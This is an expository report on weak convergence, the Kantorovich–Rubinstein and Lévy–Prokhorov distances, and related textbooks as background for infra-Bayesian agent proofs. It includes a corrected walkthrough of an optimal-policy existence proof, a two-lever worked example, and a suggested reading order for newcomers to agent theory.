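On the whole numbers, the two senses of "weak" agree. A signed measure on them is a summable list of numbers, and the continuous linear functionals on such lists are exactly the bounded lists, which are also the bounded continuous functions. Gigli's example of a weak topology without a metric depends on this agreement. He also uses "weak", "narrow" and "vague" as synonyms. Many other books use "vague" for convergence tested only on continuous functions that are 0 outside a compact set. Under that definition, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … converge vaguely to the zero measure, although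 they have no weak limit.

Bogachev's KR norm bounds the values of its test functions and Villani's W₁ does not, so an upper bound on the W₁ distance between two measures also holds for the KR norm of their difference, but not conversely. Gigli uses Villani's scale for total variation, which gives twice the value that many agent papers use.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Billingsley calls the Prokhorov distance, also has two definitions. Let F^r be the set of points at distance less than r from F. Gigli takes the infimum of all r such that both p(F) ≤ q(F^r) + r and q(F) ≤ p(F^r) + r hold for every Borel set F. Landsman requires only the inequality p(F) ≤ q(F^r) + r, for closed F. For probability measures, the definitions agree. To get the missing inequality for a closed set F, apply the given one to the complement of F^r. No point of F lies within r of that complement, so

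1 − p(F^r) ≤ 1 − q(F) + r,

which rearranges to q(F) ≤ p(F^r) + r.

The argument relies on p and q both having total mass 1. If p is the zero measure and q is a point mass, the one-sided formula gives distance 0. Measures in infradistributions can have different total masses, so a proof about them needs both inequalities.

The Lévy–Prokhorov and KR distances between the same two distributions can also differ greatly. If m puts probability 0.99 on 0 and 0.01 on 100, its Lévy–Prokhorov distance from the point mass at 0 is 0.01, but its KR distance is 1.

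The terms "upper semicontinuous" and "upper hemicontinuous" cause more trouble, because some books use the first for both ideas. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain, defines a function f as upper semicontinuous if the set where f < y is open for every number y. Such a function can jump up at a point, as when f is 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else. This f is upper semicontinuous, but the correspondence whose value at x is the single point f(x) is not upper hemicontinuous, because a correspondence with one-point values is upper hemicontinuous only if the underlying function is continuous.

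If f is bounded and non-negative, the correspondence that maps x to the interval [0, f(x)] is upper hemicontinuous exactly when f is upper semicontinuous. In the example, the interval is [0, 1] at 0 and {0} everywhere else. A reader who finds "upper semicontinuous" in a book should check whether the values are numbers or sets, and whether the agent maximises reward or minimises loss, because minimising requires lower semicontinuity instead.

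By Billingsley's Theorem 1.1, every Borel probability measure on a metric space is regular, meaning that closed sets approximate each Borel set from inside and open sets approximate it from outside. For a Radon probability measure, compact sets must also approximate each Borel set from inside. Books on locally compact spaces often include this condition in "regular", especially when stating the Riesz theorem. Miller uses "strongly regular" and "strongly tight" for versions in which a countable union of closed or compact sets, respectively, contains all the mass.

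On a Polish space, every Borel probability measure is Radon. Gigli derives this from Prokhorov's theorem, because a single measure forms a compact family and compact families are tight.

Without completeness, a measure can be regular but not Radon. By the axiom of choice, there is a subset B of [0, 1] such that B and its complement both meet every uncountable closed subset of [0, 1]. Every compact subset of B is then countable. Every Borel set that contains B has length 1, because otherwise its complement would contain an uncountable closed set that misses B. We can define a probability measure on B by giving E ∩ B the length of E, for every Borel subset E of [0, 1]. This measure is regular, but every compact subset of B has probability 0. The family containing only this measure is compact but not tight, so the converse half of Prokhorov's theorem can fail when the space is not Polish.

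### Four shorter texts

The next table tests four shorter texts against the same twelve rows. "Proof" means a complete proof, and "stated" means a statement without one.

| Theorem | Gigli | Miller | Grand-Clément, appendix | Landsman, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riesz representation | 4.2, Polish, proof | — | — | — |
| Portmanteau theorem | — | — | — | One criterion, stated |
| Δ(X) is compact or Polish | 5.5, Polish, proof | 9.4–9.5, zero-dimensional, proof | — | Both, stated |
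| Prokhorov's theorem | 5.2, Polish, proof | — | — | — |
| Separation of convex sets | — | — | A.6, finite-dimensional, stated | — |
| Measurable selection | 8.1 and 9.6, proof | — | — | — |
| Disintegration | 6.2, Polish, proof | 11.7, standard Borel, proof | — | — |
| Kolmogorov's extension theorem | 7.1, Polish, proof | 8.3, whole numbers, proof | — | — |
| KR duality; Hausdorff distance; Berge; Michael | — | — | — | — |

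None of the shorter texts covers the last row, so a reader who needs those theorems in their general form still needs both Villani's book and Aliprantis and Border's. Gigli's 17 pages cover half of the rows. His account of disintegration and Kolmogorov's theorem takes three pages, while Bogachev's Sections 7.7 and 10.4 take 21 pages but allow more general spaces.

Gigli's Theorem 4.2 is a form of the Daniell–Stone theorem, which closes the gap in *LBIT Proofs 1*. By Theorem 4.2, a continuous linear functional L on C_b(X), where X is a Polish space, is integration against a finite signed measure exactly when L(fφₙ) tends to 0 for every f in C_b(X) and every sequence of functions φₙ in C_b(X) that decreases to 0 at each point. Splitting f into its positive and negative parts shows that it is enough that L(φₙ) tends to 0 for every such sequence.

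The Riesz theorem also gives Gigli a shorter proof of the main half of Prokhorov's theorem than Billingsley's:

1. For a tight sequence of probability measures mₙ, choose compact sets K₁, K₂, … such that mₙ gives the complement of Kᵢ probability below 1/i for every n.
2. On each Kᵢ, the restrictions of the mₙ have a weakly convergent subsequence, by the Riesz and Alaoglu theorems. A diagonal argument gives one subsequence that works for every i. Let νᵢ be the limit on Kᵢ.
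3. For a function f with values between −1 and 1, the integrals under νᵢ and νⱼ differ by at most 1/i + 1/j. The νᵢ therefore form a Cauchy sequence in total variation and converge to a measure ν.
4. The subsequence converges weakly to ν, because its part outside Kᵢ contributes at most 1/i.

The notes end with a theorem of Alexandrov that is easy to overlook when reading the five books' chapters on Prokhorov's theorem. On a Polish space, if the expectation of every bounded Lipschitz function under mₙ converges, then the sequence mₙ is tight and has a weak limit. So if every bounded Lipschitz loss on a Polish space of observations has a convergent expectation, we don't need to check separately that no mass escapes. The point masses at 1, 2, 3, … don't meet this condition, because the expectation of a loss that is 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd numbers alternates between 0 and 1.

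Gigli keeps the notes short by leaving many small steps to the reader. The proof of Theorem 4.2 also has a misprint: a cut-off function should be supported where |φ| ≥ ε, not where |φ| ≤ ε. One of the four exercises is to prove that C_b(X) is separable exactly when X is compact, which is why a countable dense list of losses is available only on compact spaces. For Polish spaces, Proposition 3.4 gives a substitute: a countable family of Lipschitz functions that determines weak convergence, because every bounded continuous function is the limit of an increasing sequence from the family.

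Miller's notes are about 43 pages long and much narrower, but they suit the space of histories well. His Proposition 8.3 concerns sequences of whole numbers, which can code histories with countably many possible pairs. If the probability of every finite history equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations, these probabilities extend to a measure on infinite histories. Compactness gave this result for finitely many pairs, but infinitely many pairs need another argument.

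Miller uses induction on trees without infinite branches, but a direct argument also works. Suppose a cylinder splits into countably many disjoint cylinders, called pieces, whose probabilities do not add up to its own. Call the difference the cylinder's error, and define the error of any smaller cylinder the same way, using the parts of the pieces inside it. A cylinder's error is the sum of the errors of its one-step continuations, so if it is non-zero, at least one continuation also has a non-zero error. Repeatedly choosing such a continuation gives an infinite history. This history belongs to some piece, and once a chosen continuation lies inside that piece, its error is 0, which is a contradiction. The proof needs neither compactness nor the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, so it is the quickest route for a theorist whose observations have countably many possible values, such as counts of seeds.

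Miller's Proposition 7.4 also bears directly on learning. In the space of histories, any two cylinders are either nested or disjoint. By the proposition, if the distribution m has a density with respect to m′, then for m′-almost every history the density is the limit, as n grows, of the ratio of the probabilities that m and m′ give to the first n pairs.

For example, suppose a Bayesian bird keeps pressing one of two levers, which release a seed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and initially gives each lever probability 1/2 of being the one it is pressing. Let m be the distribution over histories for the 0.4 lever, and let m′ be the equal mixture of the distributions for both levers. By the law of large numbers, m has density 2 with respect to m′ on histories where the frequency of seeds tends to 0.4, and density 0 where it tends to 0.6. After n presses, the bird's posterior probability for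 the 0.4 lever is half the ratio of the probabilities that m and m′ assign to the history so far. With probability 1, this posterior tends to 1 if the bird is pressing the 0.4 lever and to 0 if it is pressing the other. Six seeds in the first ten presses would lower it from 0.50 to 0.31.

Miller proves disintegration without the compact sets Gigli uses, by recoding X as a compact space in which the sets that are both open and closed form a basis. On such sets, finite additivity implies countable additivity. The recoding relies on the isomorphism theorem for standard Borel spaces, which Miller quotes without proof, so his account isn't self-contained.

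Grand-Clément's appendix on topology and convex analysis is two pages long and contains no proofs. Its separation theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. The appendix includes Sion's minimax theorem, which the third edition of Aliprantis and Border lacks, but only for compact convex subsets of Euclidean spaces. Credal sets over infinite histories are usually infinite-dimensional, so this version doesn't apply to them. The exercises are in the first three chapters of the main text.

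The appendix contains enough to prove that a best policy exists. For each environment, the expected discounted loss is continuous in the policy. The worst-case loss over any set of environments is a supremum of continuous functions, so it is lower semicontinuous. Since the space of policies is compact, Weierstrass's theorem implies that some policy minimises this worst-case loss. The appendix states the theorem for maximising rewards.

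This also covers crisp causal laws, because adding mixtures and weak limits doesn't change the worst case of a continuous loss. A theorist who only needs to prove that a best policy exists can therefore skip hemicontinuity and Berge's theorem. Proving that the worst-case loss is continuous still requires them.

Landsman's supplement on Polish and standard Borel spaces is also two pages of statements. The chapter before it is more useful to a reader of the infradistribution proofs, because it works out a convex conjugate in full. For distributions p and q, let S(p, q) be the relative entropy, the expectation of log(p/q) under p, or infinity if p has no density with respect to q. Landsman proves that, for every bounded continuous function E,

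log ∫ e^E dq = sup over p of p(E) − S(p, q).

One half follows from Jensen's inequality and the other from choosing p with density proportional to e^E. If we set E = −f and change signs, we get

−log ∫ e^(−f) dq = inf over p of p(f) + S(p, q).

On a compact space, the left side is a function h(f) with all the properties of an infradistribution's functional. The right side gives pairs (p, b) with b = S(p, q). Suppose q describes a lever that releases seeds half the time, and the reward is 1 for seeds and 0 for none. Then h(f) = 0.38, and the minimum is at p = 0.27, where the expected reward is 0.27 and the entropy is 0.11. A reader who has only the Wikipedia page that *LBIT Proofs 1* recommends could learn more from this example.

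The volume on topological measure spaces in Fremlin's free treatise ran to 945 pages before he split it into two parts. A results-only version is convenient for checking the hypotheses of a theorem. Section 436 covers measures defined from linear functionals, and Sections 452 and 453 cover disintegration. Fremlin expects a sound background in general topology and recommends having the three earlier volumes at hand. His definition of a Radon measure also requires every subset of a set of measure 0 to be measurable, so his Radon measures have larger domains than Borel measures.

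### Formal proofs in Mathlib

Mathlib is a community library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It includes Tychonoff's theorem, Hahn–Banach separation, Alaoglu's theorem, the portmanteau theorem and the isomorphism theorem for standard Borel spaces. It also has disintegration, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a version of the Riesz theorem for locally compact spaces, and the compactness of the space of non-empty compact subsets of a compact metric space. Prokhorov's theorem was added more recently. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality and Michael's theorem appear to be missing, but the library grows quickly, so its online documentation is worth checking.

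For a learner, Mathlib's theorem statements are more useful than its proofs, because a Lean theorem has to list or inherit every assumption explicitly, while textbooks often fix theirs at the start of a chapter. For example, Mathlib's disintegration theorem splits a distribution on pairs (y, x) into conditional distributions of x given y. It requires the space of x to be standard Borel but allows y to come from any measurable space. Gigli similarly notes that his own proof uses only that countably many sets generate the measurable sets of Y and that single points are measurable.

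The library's method of proof is also worth knowing, because we can follow it without Lean:

1. Code x as a real number, which is possible because its space is standard Borel.
2. For each rational number r, use the Radon–Nikodym theorem to find the conditional probability F(r|y) that x ≤ r.
3. For almost every y, these numbers increase with r, from 0 in the limit r → −∞ to 1 in the limit r → ∞.
4. Extend F to all real numbers by taking limits from the right. The result is the distribution function of x given y.

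The Lean code is hard reading for a newcomer. It uses filters, which give a more general notion of convergence, instead of sequences, and it splits proofs into many small lemmas with little explanation of why they matter. Someone who already writes Lean could use it to check a doubtful step in an agent paper. Such a check would catch the faulty step in *LBIT Proofs 1* about linear functionals on C_b(X).

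## Can a reader follow one full proof with these chapters?

A reader who knows undergraduate real analysis can follow a full proof with parts of Billingsley and of Aliprantis and Border. The test case is the 2025 credal-set proof, in part three of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, that an agent with a prior over crisp causal laws has an optimal policy. The reader has to supply an argument that one step, Proposition 1, leaves out.

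### The result

Let A and O be finite. A set E of environments generates a crisp causal law Λ, which maps each policy π to Λ(π), the smallest closed convex set containing μ^π for every μ in E. The loss g(π) is a continuous function from histories to numbers between 0 and 1. It may depend on the policy, as long as it does so continuously. The worst-case loss of π under Λ is

v_Λ(π) = max over m in Λ(π) of m(g(π)).

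The agent minimises F(π) = ζ₁v₁(π) + ζ₂v₂(π) + …, where ζᵢ is the probability that the prior ζ gives to the law Λᵢ, and vᵢ(π) is the worst-case loss of policy π under Λᵢ. Corollary 1 states that some policy minimises F and that the set of minimising policies is closed. Because a continuous function on a non-empty compact space attains its minimum, it is enough to show that the space of policies is compact and F is continuous.

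### Histories and policies

Lemma 1 states that (A×O)^ω is a compact metric space. The proof uses Tychonoff's theorem for the product topology, then shows that every ball in the metric d is open in that topology. With γ = 0.9, for example, the ball of radius 0.5 around h contains the histories that share h's first seven pairs, because 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and 0.9⁷ = 0.48. In several places the printed proof has d(h, h′) where it should have t(h, h′), the time of first difference. Read literally, these lines would require distances of at least 7 in this example, but no distance in the space exceeds 1. The appendix of Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* covers compactness of countable products.

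Lemma 2 lets the later proofs test continuity with sequences of policies. The printed proof indexes a policy's coordinates by infinite histories, but a policy acts after finite ones. This matters because there are uncountably many infinite histories, and sequences are not enough to test continuity on an uncountable product.

We can avoid both this lemma and the complication that a deterministic policy is defined only on histories it can produce. Such a policy's past actions follow from its past observations, so we can write it as a function from finite observation sequences to actions. The space of policies is then a countable product of copies of A. Let T(π, π′) be the length of the shortest observation sequence after which π and π′ act differently, and let d(π, π′) = γ^T(π,π′), with d(π, π) = 0. Since d is a metric, sequences suffice, and the space is compact by the same argument as for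 histories.

### Proposition 1: do the whole sets converge?

Proposition 1 states that Λ is continuous in the Hausdorff distance, where the distance between individual distributions must be the KR distance. The post that introduces crisp causal laws illustrates the Hausdorff distance with total variation, under which the proposition is false. If πₙ presses lever 1 for n steps and lever 2 afterwards, its distributions over histories are at total variation distance 1 from those of the policy that always presses lever 1, for every n.

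The proof takes policies πₙ that converge to π. For any T, πₙ and π agree for the first T steps once n is large enough. By the bound already derived with couplings, in every environment μ and for every f with Lipschitz constant 1,

|μ^πₙ(f) − μ^π(f)| ≤ γ^T.

The printed proof first derives that μ^πₙ converges to μ^π for each μ in E, and from this that Λ(πₙ) converges to Λ(π). The second step needs more than convergence for each environment, because the rate of convergence could differ across infinitely many environments.

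*Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, part of the 2020 foundational theory, covers a setting where this can happen. In its policy-selection environments, observations can depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do later. Let environment e_k release seeds at step 0 if the bird's policy would press lever 2 at step k, and otherwise never release any. Let π always press lever 1, and let πₙ match π except at step n, where it presses lever 2.

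For any fixed k, environment e_k releases no seeds under πₙ once n exceeds k, so its history converges to its history under π. But for every n, environment eₙ releases seeds at step 0 under πₙ, so the set for πₙ contains a distribution at distance 1 from the only distribution in the set for π. The sets therefore don't converge.

For this reason, Theorem 7 in *Proofs Section 2.3* assumes a "bounded modulus of continuity". This means that for each ε there is a length of time such that, if two policies agree for that long, their distributions over histories are within ε of each other in every environment in the set. The proof then pairs the distribution that π produces in environment e with the one π′ produces in e.

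Ordinary environments respond only to what has already happened, and the bound γ^T is the same for all of them. How large n must be to reach this bound depends only on the policies. So for such n, every μ^πₙ is within γ^T of some μ^π, and vice versa.

The definition of Λ(π) also includes mixtures and limits, so we have to check that the bound survives them:

1. If m is a mixture of the distributions μᵢ^πₙ with weights aᵢ, pair it with the mixture of the μᵢ^π with the same weights. For any f with Lipschitz constant 1, their expectations differ by at most the weighted average of differences that are each at most γ^T, so the mixtures are within γ^T of each other.
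2. If m is a limit of such mixtures, choose a mixture m′ within ε of m. The partner of m′ is in Λ(π) and lies within γ^T + ε of m. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the distance from m to Λ(π) is at most γ^T.
3. Exchange πₙ and π to get the same bound for the members of Λ(π).

The Hausdorff distance between Λ(πₙ) and Λ(π) is therefore at most γ^T. In terms of the metric on policies, it is at most d(πₙ, π), and this bound is stronger than the continuity in Proposition 1.

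This also has a shorter proof. The Hausdorff distance between credal sets is the largest difference between their worst cases over all f with Lipschitz constant 1, and mixtures and limits don't change those worst cases. So it is enough to compare, for each such f, the supremum of μ^πₙ(f) over E with the supremum of μ^π(f) over E, and these differ by at most γ^T. Sections 3.16–3.17 and 7.10–7.11 of Aliprantis and Border teach the facts behind the two proofs.

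### Lemmas 3, 4 and 5: the worst case for one policy

Lemma 3 states that m(f) is continuous in m under the KR distance, for every continuous f with values between 0 and 1. This is the direction of Villani's Theorem 6.9 that the proofs need. The lemma's proof uses rescaling and Lipschitz approximation, and it needs a small repair. It divides a function f with Lipschitz constant K by K, but if K is below 1, f/K may exceed 1 and no longer be an allowed test function. In that case f is already 1-Lipschitz and needs no rescaling.

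By Lemma 4, some member of a credal set attains the worst case. The proof assumes compactness, which follows from Prokhorov's theorem (Billingsley, Section 5) and the fact that weak and KR convergence agree on a compact space (Villani, Chapter 6, or the short proof using Arzelà–Ascoli).

Lemma 5 states that, for losses that depend on the policy, replacing g(πₙ) with g(π) changes the worst case over Λ(πₙ) by an amount that tends to 0. The printed proof compares four expectations, using a worst distribution for each loss. One comparison is enough, because if two functions differ by at most ε at every history, their expectations differ by at most ε under every m, and so do their largest expectations over any set.

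The printed proof also uses the Heine–Cantor theorem to show that g is uniformly continuous, but continuity at π is enough because the lemma concerns only one limit. Continuity at π implies that the largest difference between g(πₙ) and g(π) over all histories tends to 0.

### Proposition 2 and Berge's theorem

Proposition 2 states that v_Λ is continuous. Lemma 5 lets us keep the loss fixed at f = g(π) while πₙ converges to π. The proof bounds the worst case from both sides, as in the proof of Berge's maximum theorem. Proposition 1 gives members of Λ(πₙ) that converge to a worst distribution in Λ(π). By Lemma 3, their expected losses converge, so the worst case cannot jump up at π. Because the distances from the worst distributions in Λ(πₙ) to Λ(π) tend to 0 and Λ(π) is compact, the worst case cannot jump down either.

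In fact, the proposition is an instance of Berge's theorem (Aliprantis and Border, Section 17.5). The parameter is the policy, the correspondence is Λ, and the function to maximise is m(g(π)). To apply the theorem, we check that

- Λ(π) is non-empty and compact, by Prokhorov's theorem;
- Λ is continuous, by Proposition 1;
- m(g(π)) is continuous in π and m together.

The last condition follows from the inequality

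|mₙ(g(πₙ)) − m(g(π))| ≤ max |g(πₙ) − g(π)| + |mₙ(g(π)) − m(g(π))|,

where the maximum is over histories. Its first term tends to 0 because g is continuous, and its second by Lemma 3.

The short proof also shows that the set of worst distributions is upper hemicontinuous in the policy, a result not stated in the direct proof. So if policies converge, any limit of their worst distributions is a worst distribution for the limiting policy. But a reader who hasn't met correspondences will probably find the direct proof quicker. It uses only sequences, while the short one also requires the equivalence between Hausdorff continuity and the two kinds of hemicontinuity.

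For the usual discounted loss, a simpler argument can replace both proofs. Total loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so if two policies agree for T steps, their expected losses differ by at most γ^T in every environment, and so do their worst-case losses. This argument needs neither Prokhorov's theorem nor Proposition 1. With γ = 0.9, any policy that agrees with an optimal one for 44 steps has a worst-case loss within 0.01 of the optimum. The general proposition is useful when the loss is continuous but not Lipschitz, or when it depends on the policy.

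### Corollary 1: adding the prior

The printed text leaves Corollary 1 to "a standard continuity argument", which is short. Each vᵢ is continuous and lies between 0 and 1, so cutting the sum F after N terms changes it by at most ζ_{N+1} + ζ_{N+2} + …, whatever the policy. This bound tends to 0 as N grows, so F is a uniform limit of continuous functions and therefore continuous. Since the space of policies is compact, F attains its minimum. The minimising policies form a closed set because F is continuous and they are the points where it equals its minimum.

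If the prior puts probability 1 on one law and that law has one environment, the corollary is the classical existence result in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, restricted to deterministic policies. The proof of that result has a gap similar to the one in Proposition 1. The third lemma in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* states that the loss up to one finite horizon approximates the total loss well for all policies far enough along a convergent sequence. But its proof fixes a policy and then finds a horizon by dominated convergence, so the horizon may depend on the policy. Discounting again supplies the uniform bound, because the loss after step N is at most γ^(N+1) for every history, and hence for every distribution. The main text of *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* correctly describes the approximation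 as uniform over all probability distributions.

### Two levers, two environments, two steps

Suppose the bird presses a lever twice and γ = 0.5. Its loss is 0.5ℓ₀ + 0.25ℓ₁, where ℓₜ is 1 if the press at step t releases no seeds and 0 otherwise. The law has two environments:

- In environment 1, lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.4.
- In environment 2, the probabilities are 0.2 for lever 1 and 0.6 for lever 2.

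A policy picks a first lever, then a lever for each possible first observation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

| First press | After seeds | After no seeds | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 | Lever 1 | Lever 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lever 1 | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 1 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
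| Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lever 2 | Lever 1 | Lever 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lever 2 | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Lever 2 | Lever 2 | Lever 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 | **0.39** |
| Lever 2 | Lever 2 | Lever 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The best policy is to press lever 2 first and switch only if it gives no seeds. In environment 1, the first press fails with probability 0.6, which adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the loss. The second press fails with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, which adds 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. A Bayesian bird that gave each environment probability 1/2 would start with lever 1 and also switch only after no seeds. Its average loss would be 0.345, but its worst-case loss would be 0.52.

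We can check the bound in Proposition 1 on the best policy and the policy whose second press is always lever 1. They agree on the first press, so T = 1 and the bound is 0.5. They act differently only after seeds, which appear with probability 0.4 in environment 1 and 0.6 in environment 2. Since the actions are part of the history, the two histories differ from step 1 onwards in exactly those cases. If the bird does the same thing in every case after the second press, the KR distances are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in environment 1 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in environment 2, both below the bound. The worst-case losses differ by only 0.01.

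The convex hull in the definition of Λ mixes whole environments, as if a coin toss before the first press chose one of them. If w is the probability of environment 1, the best policy's expected loss is 0.39w + 0.34(1 − w). This is largest at w = 1, so the mixtures don't change the worst case.

If the environment could change between presses, the set E would be larger. The first observation would then not help predict the result of the second press. On that press, lever 1 could fail with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.6. The best policy would be to press lever 2 twice, with a worst-case loss of 0.45.

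With a prior over laws, the agent takes the worst case separately within each law and then averages over the laws. Suppose a second law contains only environment 1 and has prior probability 0.3. The best policy under the first law alone has a loss of 0.39 under each law, so its overall loss is also 0.39. Pressing lever 2 and then lever 1, whatever happens, has an overall loss of 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.385, the lowest of the eight policies.

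The bird could do better by randomising. Under the first law alone, if it follows the best deterministic policy with probability 7/8 and the Bayesian bird's policy with probability 1/8, its expected loss is 0.3625 in both environments, below the 0.39 guaranteed without randomising. Randomising can help against a set of environments, though it never helps in a single known environment.

Corollary 1 covers only deterministic policies. To include randomised ones, the post on crisp causal laws treats the choice of probabilities as an action and the outcome of the random draw as part of the observation. This makes the set of actions infinite, so policies can converge without ever agreeing exactly. For example, coins with bias 1/8 + 1/n approach a coin with bias 1/8, but a bird that uses any of them differs from the limiting policy at the first step, so the bound γ^T doesn't help. Extending the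 proof requires a distance that treats nearby biases as close, and one modulus of continuity for all the environments, as in Theorem 7.

### What a reader must know to check the proof unaided

The books by Rudin, Munkres and Folland below are the ones that *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* names as standard references.

- **Real analysis:** compactness by subsequences, lim inf and lim sup, minima of continuous functions on compact spaces, and uniform limits. Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis* covers these.
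- **Product spaces:** why policies converge exactly when they eventually agree after each finite observation sequence. The reader can use James Munkres's *Topology* or Billingsley's appendix.
- **Integration:** linearity and monotonicity of expectations, and the extension of cylinder probabilities to a measure. Gerald Folland's *Real Analysis* covers these, as does Billingsley's *Probability and Measure*.
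- **Weak convergence:** the portmanteau theorem and Prokhorov's theorem, from Sections 1, 2 and 5 of Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures*.
- **KR distance:** its definition by test functions and its agreement with weak convergence on a compact space. Chapter 6 of Villani covers this, but the two short proofs are enough.
- **Distances between sets:** the Hausdorff distance, from Sections 3.16–3.17 of Aliprantis and Border. Sections 17.1–17.5 are necessary only for the short proof of Proposition 2.
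- **Order of quantifiers:** the difference between "for every environment there is an n" and "there is an n that works for every environment". The gap in Proposition 1 depends on this distinction.

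## In what order should a newcomer read?

A newcomer should learn metric spaces and basic measure theory, then weak convergence from Billingsley, and after that only what their chosen papers depend on. Some papers depend on nothing from the five books. Agent theorists' published advice mostly concerns their wider research programme and covers little topological measure theory.

### What agent theorists recommend

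Kosoy publishes a reading list for people who want to work on her learning-theoretic agenda. She uses it with the trainees she mentors through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with researchers, and keeps it more or less up to date. The list covers topics from complexity theory, lambda calculus and category theory to bandits and reinforcement learning, but includes none of the five books. It has Erwin Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications*, especially Chapters 1 to 4, for functional analysis, and Richard Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*, especially Chapters 4 to 6, for probability. Kosoy warns that she hasn't read all of every entry and that better sources may exist.

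Kreyszig's four chapters cover metric spaces, Banach spaces, Hilbert spaces and the Hahn–Banach theorem in about 300 pages, and they assume no measure theory. They suit a reader who wants to learn the duality theorems. But the agent proofs listed earlier don't use Chapter 3, which is about 80 pages on Hilbert spaces.

The contents of Durrett's chapters depend on the edition, which Kosoy's list doesn't give. In the fifth edition (2019), Chapters 4 to 6 cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems. In the fourth, they cover random walks, martingales and Markov chains. Both editions cover weak convergence in Chapter 3, but only for distributions on Euclidean space. The list also has no topology text, although MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the description of Kosoy's mentoring track, lists general topology as expected background, along with probability, functional analysis and the theory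 of computation. Someone who reads only the recommended chapters may first meet Prokhorov's theorem in a proof that uses it without naming it.

Two sets of recordings accompany the list. *Video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* collects Kosoy's lectures to her MATS trainees in winter 2024. *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* comes from a course that Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised, and includes homework and notes. The organisers asked for the mathematical dexterity of a university maths major, but not for knowledge of particular fields. These lectures teach learning theory, so they don't replace the textbooks on weak convergence.

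Appel and Kosoy now recommend that beginners learn infra-Bayesianism from Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because their own 2020 posts use obsolete notation and weren't written with teaching in mind. Those posts, which include *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and appear under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, still contain results that are not available elsewhere. They assume topology and linear algebra but explain functional analysis as they go, and Appel and Kosoy warn that the proof sections are hard.

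Appel argues in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* that readers who want to prove things themselves need problems more than the posts. *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program* reaches a similar view. The research guides that the programme's organiser tried to write for newcomers took far more preliminary reading and mathematics than expected, which delayed the programme. Next time, the organiser would start from a reading list that includes Gelb's sequence and Appel's exercises.

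### Learning on demand or in advance?

Some people who work on AI safety advise newcomers to learn mathematics only when a paper requires it. Learning the foundations well takes years, and much of what a student learns in advance may never be useful. Learning on demand also helps motivation, because the student can see what each theorem is for. The opposing argument is that people without foundations may not notice what they are missing.

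*Study guide*, a long list of subjects for future alignment theorists, recommends wide study but also says that skipping prerequisites is often a good idea. One commenter agreed about skipping prerequisites but thought the list was too big for anyone to cover in a reasonable time, and suggested that newcomers look for mentors.

Reading the five textbooks in full before any agent papers would be wasteful, because the sections recommended in this report make up about a tenth of their more than 2,500 pages. But learning on demand works only if readers notice each gap, which is difficult in agent proofs. A reader who looked up only the theorems that the proofs name would probably miss the unnamed use of Prokhorov's theorem, the missing uniform bound in Proposition 1 and the wrong dual space in *LBIT Proofs 1*.

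It therefore makes sense to learn a small core in advance and the rest as needed. The core is proof-writing, the order of quantifiers, compactness, basic integration, and weak convergence. Some people who favor learning as needed also think proof-writing should be learned in advance.

David Fremlin makes a similar compromise in the *Appendix to Volume 2* of his treatise on measure theory. He hopes his readers will one day study topology, functional analysis and set theory in depth, but he doesn't want to make them take courses first, so the appendix collects the results the volume uses.

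No study seems to compare these routes. The only evidence is mentors' and organisers' descriptions of their own programmes, so the order below is based on which theorems depend on which, and which ones the agent proofs use.

### A staged order

Page counts refer to the editions used earlier. The count for the first stage is approximate.

| Stage | Reading | Pages | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metric spaces and measures | Rudin, *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, Chapters 2, 4 and 7; Billingsley, *Probability and Measure*, Sections 2–3, 10–11, 13 and 15–16 | 150 | A few from each chapter or section |
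| 2. Weak convergence | Billingsley, *Convergence of Probability Measures*, Sections 1, 2 and 5 | 27 | Start with Problems 2.6 and 5.3 |
| 3. KR distance | Villani, *Optimal Transport: Old and New*, parts of Chapters 1 and 4–6 | 40 | The problems in Villani's shorter book |
| 4. Sets of measures | Aliprantis and Border, 3.16–3.17, 7.10–7.11 and 17.1–17.5 | 34 | Berge's theorem for the bird's bet |
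| 4. Duality | Aliprantis and Border, 5.9–5.14, 6.5–6.6 and 14.1–14.3 | 37 | *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* |
| 5. Measurable selection | Srivastava, or Kechris as a reference | 60–70 | Srivastava's exercises |
| 5. Signed measures | Bogachev, *Measure Theory*, 8.1 and 8.6 | 16 | Those he marks for self-study |
| 5. Building and splitting measures | Bogachev, *Measure Theory*, 7.7, 10.4 and 10.6–10.7 | 31 | Those he marks for self-study |

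Metric spaces and measures come first because Billingsley's book on convergence assumes both. A newcomer could reasonably read the first two parts of Gelb's sequence even earlier, since they explain what the theory is for and need little topology. Kreyszig's Chapter 1 introduces metric spaces more gently than Rudin does, but Kreyszig doesn't cover compactness until Chapter 2.

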